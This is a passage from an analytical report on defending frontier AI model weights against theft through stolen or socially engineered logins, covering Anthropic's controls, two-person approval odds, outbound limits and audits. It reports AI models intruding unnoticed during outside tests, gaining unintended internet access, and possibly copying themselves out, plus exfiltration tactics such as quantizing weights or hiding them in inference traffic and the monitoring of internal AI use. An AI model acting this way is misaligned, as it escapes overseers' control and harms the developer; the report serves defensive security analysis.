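A better test would use RAND's own definitions. A company that believes it has reached SL3 could give ten experienced testers several months and $1 million, and see whether they can get to the weights. SL3 already calls for well-funded outside testers. If ten such teams all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level, but the result would be much firmer evidence than a panel's opinion.

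AI agents may also make the attacker scale out of date, because it measures capacity in people, time and money. The workshop took place more than a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If a hobbyist can rent agents that do the work of several professionals, an attack with an OC1 budget could soon have the skill of OC2 or OC3. A company that chose its level of defence based on who might attack it in 2025 would then need to reassess that choice.

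## What AI companies say they do: two-person approval, outbound limits and hardware keys

RAND's experts recommended defences, but only the companies know which ones they use. Anthropic has described its own defences in a series of documents since 2023, so readers can compare its early plans with the gaps it later admitted. Outsiders can't check most of these statements, and the company leaves out details that would help an attacker.

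Three of its measures matter most against login theft. Hardware security keys make a login harder to steal, two-person approval means one stolen login isn't enough, and outbound limits slow down a thief who gets past both.

### Anthropic's measures in 2025

Anthropic promises stronger protections for more capable models in its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains how the company applied the third level, ASL-3, to its model Claude Opus 4. (ASL-3 is separate from RAND's SL3, despite the similar name.) The security half of ASL-3 is meant to protect model weights against most attackers, including criminal gangs and industrial spies.

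Anthropic said it had added more than 100 controls. An employee who needs access to the weights has to go through four steps:

1. The employee authenticates with a physical security key.
2. The employee gives a reason for the request.
3. A second person authorises it at the time of the request.
4. The permission runs out automatically after a limited period.

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) recommends two-person approval for every system involved in developing, training or running frontier models, and compares it to a vault that two people open with two keys. The company's 2025 account describes it only for weights, so a thief who wants research code may never encounter it.

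Anthropic called its outbound limits preliminary and experimental. It expected them to become low enough "over time" to make it very difficult to steal weights unnoticed, which implies that they weren't yet low enough in May 2025. The work had already helped the company learn what data was leaving its systems, which it had to know before it could limit the flow.

Employees' computers run only software that the company has approved. This blocks a lot of malware, and should also prevent an employee from installing a remote-control program at a caller's request.

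Anthropic also reported that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or closely related jobs, near the bottom of the 5% to 10% range its policy expected. The figure reflects how much effort Anthropic was making but provides little evidence of how well the defences worked.

### The insiders Anthropic leaves out

ASL-3 is not meant to stop states that specifically target Anthropic, about ten other groups with state-level resources, or "sophisticated insiders". The last term is misleading because it refers to access rather than skill. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic defines sophisticated insiders as people who have lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access to them. Any other insider counts as basic, however skilled.

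Until 14 May 2025, Anthropic explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to the version history of its policy (Anthropic, 2026). It then widened the exclusion, in the same month that it first applied the standard. Anthropic described the change as a minor revision to a footnote, but the change seems more than minor because the promise no longer covers the employees with the most direct route to the weights.

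There is a reasonable case for the exclusion. Anthropic says that defending against these insiders would take more investment in security than it has made, and stating the exclusion openly is better than promising protection it can't provide. Two-person approval still makes theft harder for these employees, though the company doesn't claim it would stop them.

The boundary is awkward for the attacks in this report. If a gang deceives an engineer who can request access to the weights, the attack is in scope because the attacker is a criminal group, but if the gang bribes the engineer instead, the attack is apparently out of scope. In both cases the access system receives much the same valid request from the right account, possibly on the right laptop. A company that isn't confident of stopping the bribery should therefore also have some doubts about stopping the deception.

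### What changed in 2026

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy listed the controls that each level required. The company found this too rigid, and the version that took effect in February 2026 relies more on published risk reports and a roadmap of goals. The February report describes ten controls that protect the weights. The table covers the seven most relevant to a stolen login, and its last column is inferred from the attacks described earlier.

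| Control | Obstacle for a thief with a stolen login | What could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware security keys | A fake sign-in page gets him nothing he can use | A help desk that enrols his own key |
| Approved devices only | The system refuses his computer | Control of a company laptop |
| Hourly re-authentication for powerful cloud accounts | A stolen session soon ends | Malware that waits for the next sign-in |
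| Approved network locations only | Stolen tokens fail from his own machines | Working from inside the company's network |
| Two-person approval | He needs a colleague's consent | A colleague who believes him |
| Cloud storage restrictions | He can't copy weights to an outside storage account | A slower route over the network |
| Outbound limits | Copying takes longer | Nobody notices |

Several of these are strict. A one-hour limit is much shorter than the 12 hours NIST allows at its top level, and the rules on devices and network locations would have hindered the telephone gangs of 2026, which signed in from their own computers.

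But the list doesn't show how many exceptions each control has. In 2025 Anthropic said it was working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses". The February list contains one marked redaction, in the entry on two-person approval. In the August risk report, according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six. The company has a good reason for this, since attackers could use a list of exceptions to find weak points. But a thief needs only one unprotected route to the weights, and the redactions prevent outsiders from checking whether two-person approval covers them all.

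Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in April the company decided its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because Claude Mythos Preview was a more attractive target and partly because staff were using so many AI agents. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its normal work, and most had done so by early summer.

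The company made two improvements that are directly relevant to stolen logins. It reduced the number of accounts, human and automated, with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data, and it set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. The first change implies that some accounts still had standing access three years after Anthropic recommended abolishing it, though some of those accounts may have had access only to customer data.

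In the October revision of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic plans to complete a strong majority of a long list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. It has added goals for physical security because it is building more data centres of its own. It also aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work by 1 January 2027, and to use AI to search them for signs of intruders and of misconduct by people or models. The records are presumably still incomplete.

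Anthropic removed some details from the public roadmap, partly to keep information about its current protections from attackers. It gives all full-time employees the full version. This helps staff work towards the same goals, but a caller who takes over any employee's account might be able to read it too.

### Two-person approval in numbers

Suppose each account has a 2% chance per year of falling into an attacker's hands, and these events are independent. Without two-person approval, a particular engineer's access to the weights then has a 2% chance of being misused by an outsider. If one named colleague has to approve each request, the attacker needs both accounts:

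0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 0.04%

This is 50 times better, but only if the attacker needs that particular colleague's account. If any of 50 colleagues may approve, the chance that he controls at least one of their accounts is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. The chance that he has both the engineer's account and an approver's is then 0.02 × 0.64, or about 1.3%, which is only about a third lower than the original 2%.

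| Who can approve | Chance that the attacker controls both accounts |
|---|---|
| Nobody has to | 2% (the engineer's account is enough) |
| One named colleague | 0.04% |
| Any of 5 colleagues | 0.19% |
| Any of 50 colleagues | 1.3% |

A thief may not care whose account he uses. If the same 50 people can all request access and approve each other's requests, he can use any two of their accounts, and his chance of getting two is about 26%. Without the approval rule he would need only one, and his chance would be 64%. The rule still helps, but much less than it would if he needed two particular accounts, when his chance would be 0.04%.

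A company can easily improve these odds by choosing a few approvers for each set of weights. One approver is too few, because someone has to be available at night and during holidays. With five, the risk is still only about one-seventh of what it is with 50. In a smaller group, each approver also sees more requests and knows better what a normal request looks like, although a person who approves thirty a day may stop reading them.

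The weakest assumption is that compromising one approver doesn't make it easier to compromise another. Colleagues use the same identity provider and help desk, so a fake login page that works for one of them works for all of them. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance per year that an attacker gains control of the identity provider and can act as anyone. The risk with one named approver then rises from 0.04% to about 0.54%, nearly all of it from this shared weakness. Better protection for the identity provider's administrators would reduce the risk much more than adding a third approver, which would barely change it.

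### One caller, two people

The calculation also assumes that the attacker has to take over the approver's account, but he may only need to convince the approver, an honest person with a genuine login who is used to helping colleagues.

An attacker who controls an engineer's account can send a request that looks normal because it comes from that account through the usual system. The attacker can then phone the approver, posing as the engineer or someone from IT, and explain why the request is urgent. If approvers accept 90% of such requests, the risk in the example is 0.02 × 0.9, or 1.8%, hardly better than having no rule. The true acceptance rate is unknown, but people approved about half of the fraudulent logins when Jubur and colleagues asked them to compare two codes, and judging a colleague's reason for needing a file is harder than comparing codes.

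Requiring a security key when the request is made, as Anthropic does, prevents the simplest version of this attack, because a thief with a copied session can't touch the engineer's key. He would need either to put malware on the engineer's laptop or to persuade the engineer to touch the key, which would mean deceiving two people instead of one.

Before agreeing to a request, the approver confirms it with the engineer through **a separate channel** from the one it came through, such as a video call or a conversation in person. The approver has to start the contact, because an incoming call doesn't prove who is calling. As with help-desk checks, chat and phone calls are poor choices because the attacker may control either.

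**A stated reason** gives the approver something to check. Anyone could write "Need access for debugging", but if the reason names an experiment, a job and a deadline, the approver can compare it with the team's plans. Investigators can later compare it with what the person did. A dishonest insider also has to put a lie in writing. A thief who has read the team's documents can still invent a convincing reason, so a stated reason works best together with the separate channel.

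Spending five minutes per request on both checks is reasonable for a few requests a day, but researchers will look for ways round the rule if they have to do this every hour. Anthropic's 2024 plans included research tools that let people work without direct access to the weights, which should keep requests rare enough for approvers to take each one seriously.

The second approver also has to be human. In 2025 Anthropic was using Claude to help review routine code changes, mainly to less sensitive files. This is sensible for minor edits, but a model can misjudge a plausible explanation in the same way every time, and an attacker could test the explanation on the public version of the model first.

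### How long the weights take to leave

An outbound limit works because weights are large. The time to copy them is:

time in seconds = size in bytes × 8 ÷ speed in bits per second

Copying two terabytes (16 trillion bits) at 1 gigabit per second takes about 4.4 hours, so a thief could start after the staff went home and finish before midnight. At 10 megabits per second, a hundredth of that speed, it takes 18.5 days.

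| Limit | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Amount that can leave in one day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | Everything |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | About half |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 108 gigabytes, or 5% |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 11 gigabytes, or 0.5% |

Anthropic says its weights are several terabytes, so these times are probably the right order of magnitude for any given limit. Its reports don't state the limit.

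One way a thief can shorten these times is to send data through several exits at once. If ten machines can each send 10 megabits per second, the 18.5 days become less than two. The limit therefore has to apply to the whole protected area rather than to each machine. Blocking all outbound traffic by default helps because it leaves fewer exits to watch.

The thief can also shrink the files by rounding the weights, as companies often do to save memory when they run models. Rounding each weight from 16 bits to 4 would cut the files from 2 terabytes to 500 gigabytes and the transfer time from 18.5 days to 4.6. The copy would perform somewhat worse but might still be very valuable. The thief could also take a smaller model from the same family.

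Some data has to leave the servers, since customers pay for the model's answers. A thief with enough control over the servers might hide pieces of the weights in traffic that looks like ordinary answers. Anthropic's work on what it calls inference verification could make this harder. The company has built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights, and the company now signs all the internal traffic that carries outputs. So far the signing has caught one harmless fault. Anthropic describes the aim as protecting the integrity of this traffic, so detecting hidden weights would be an additional benefit.

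Slow detection can make an outbound limit useless. At 10 megabits per second, copying 2 terabytes of weights takes 18.5 days, so a security team that needs 20 days to notice would be too late. The contractors who got hold of an API key this spring had access for weeks before an outsider told Anthropic. The intrusions by Anthropic's models during outside tests went unnoticed for about three months, long enough to copy nearly five sets of weights that size at the same rate. Neither case happened on the systems that hold the weights, which Anthropic says it monitors more closely, so its response to a real theft could be much faster. Still, a company should test how quickly its team notices a slow leak and use the result to set its limit.

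Outbound limits give research ideas almost no protection. Ten megabytes of code, enough for a large project, can be sent out in eight seconds at 10 megabits per second, and a training method may fit in one chat message. A thief can also memorise it. Anthropic's 2024 plans included measures better suited to this problem: several levels of clearance and separate compartments for training techniques. RAND later recommended similar compartments for insights.

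Anthropic said in 2025 that it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. By May 2026, after early discussions, it was sceptical that this was feasible within one or two years. In October it reported that it had prototyped a way of doing its main work under extreme security. The prototype was mostly meant to measure how much productivity would be lost, and did not focus on physical protection to match. Anthropic now plans to run some models for users in isolated environments "in the near future". This is some progress towards RAND's highest security level, but a prototype doesn't protect the weights in everyday use.

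### Vendors, clouds and contractors

An AI company's defences protect only the systems it controls, but its model weights are also stored on other companies' machines. In February 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Opus 4.6 through its own service and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. If a thief had an independent 1% chance per year of stealing the weights from each of these four, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be nearly 4%.

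Anthropic requires such partners to have equivalent protections, including multi-factor authentication, code review by more than one person, defences against insiders, and approval for access. Requiring this of partners makes sense, but the public reports don't explain how the company checks that they comply. By August, according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic was warning that new computing capacity came from providers with security of varying maturity.

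A cloud provider's employee may be able to reach the machines that hold the weights, and that person's login is only as safe as the provider's help-desk procedure for resetting it. An AI company should therefore ask each supplier how its help desk verifies a caller who has lost a security key, and who at the supplier can approve access to the AI company's storage.

Contractors who only use a model are a smaller danger to the weights, but there are far more of them. This year's incidents involving evaluators and data labellers show that a vendor's login or key can be enough to use a restricted model. In August Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking to follow a set of rules. By default, tests must run without internet access, with API keys kept outside the test environment, and the organisation should verify the set-up before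 each evaluation. A monitor must watch the model's actions and the network in real time. Keeping the keys outside also protects them from a thief who breaks into the test environment.

These rules cover organisations that run such tests. Anthropic is still developing separate rules for partners that use Mythos 5 without the usual safeguards. It is unclear whether either set will cover how partners' staff sign in. The Discord group reportedly got access to Mythos Preview through such a sign-in.

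### How OpenAI's account compares

In 2024 OpenAI described research systems with the same basic design as Anthropic's. Staff have security keys, access to sensitive weights requires approval, and the permission expires. In 2026 OpenAI also reported cutting back standing privileges, as Anthropic did. This shared weakness suggests that two-person approval is easy to introduce for new requests, but that removing the access people and programs already have is much harder.

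Anthropic requires one other person's consent, while OpenAI requires more than one person to approve, which may be stricter. If OpenAI means two approvers besides the requester, and any of 50 colleagues may serve, the risk in the earlier example falls from 1.3% to about 0.5%. If the requester counts as one of the people, the two rules are the same. OpenAI's description is two years old, and either company may have changed its rule since.

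Prosecutors in the Ding case described controls at Google that would look good in a company's security report, but those controls didn't stop Ding. Any company's list of controls, including Anthropic's, needs some independent evidence that the controls work.

### Who checks the claims

Anthropic holds several security certifications, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. For SOC 2 Type 2, an outside auditor examines whether a company's controls operated as described over a period of time. ISO 27001 covers how a company manages security risks. These audits make it less likely that a control is documented but not used, but they don't show whether a skilled team could reach the model weights through social engineering.

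Outside auditors also looked at the first design of the ASL-3 controls and made what Anthropic calls important suggestions for improvement, which it doesn't describe. The company also pays testers to attack its systems, but the 2025 account gives no results, including whether any testers reached the weights or how they tried.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, covers external review of the company's risk reports. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can request a review and approves the choice of reviewers. According to thezvi, who thinks the Trust should request a review next time, it had not done so for the August report. Outsiders can't currently judge whether the exceptions are serious, but a reviewer who could read the redacted caveats could say so without publishing them.

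In one independent test, a METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal use of AI and found several new vulnerabilities, ai.rud.is reports. By August, Anthropic had fixed some of them. The system is meant to detect misbehaving models rather than thieves, but it might also catch a thief who used a stolen login to run an AI agent.

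The system checked a quarter of the most consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of some other internal traffic. If it picks requests at random, it would have about an 18% chance of checking at least one of 100 requests that a thief made in the second group. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had since extended this monitoring to most other internal use of agents by its most advanced models, but it didn't publish new percentages.

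The critics mostly doubt that Anthropic would notice an attack. thezvi points out that in one evaluation models had unintended internet access 141,006 times without the company noticing at the time. He isn't convinced that Anthropic could reliably stop a future model from copying itself out of the company's systems. His doubt is also relevant to human thieves, who would have to get past many of the same outbound controls. He credits the company with disclosing mistakes it could have kept quiet, and the August report slightly improved his opinion of the company.

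US Rep. Casar's office is harsher, arguing in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests the company's own systems "would ever have caught these incidents".

In a post on 31 August, before the letter, Anthropic argued that its internal security didn't contribute to the three intrusions it disclosed in July, because they took place in an outside partner's environment where someone had left internet access open by mistake. It accepted that its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations, and that it had generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. Both sides have a point, because the intrusions show that the company had assumed a boundary was closed without checking, but not that an attacker could reach the weights.

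Anthropic also acknowledges in the August report that it can't stop sophisticated insiders or states with new methods of attack, and says that no other leading AI developer can either. It is in a good position to judge its own defences, but its claim about other developers is harder to verify. *Frontier AI Auditing* found that outsiders can see little of how these companies protect their systems, and Anthropic is an outsider to its competitors.

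Embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside a company with more access than usual, could see more. Anthropic has committed to having them and plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support such access, including who pays the evaluators and what protects their independence. The most useful check they could make for stolen logins is to take a random sample of requests for access to the weights and ask each approver how they knew who was asking.
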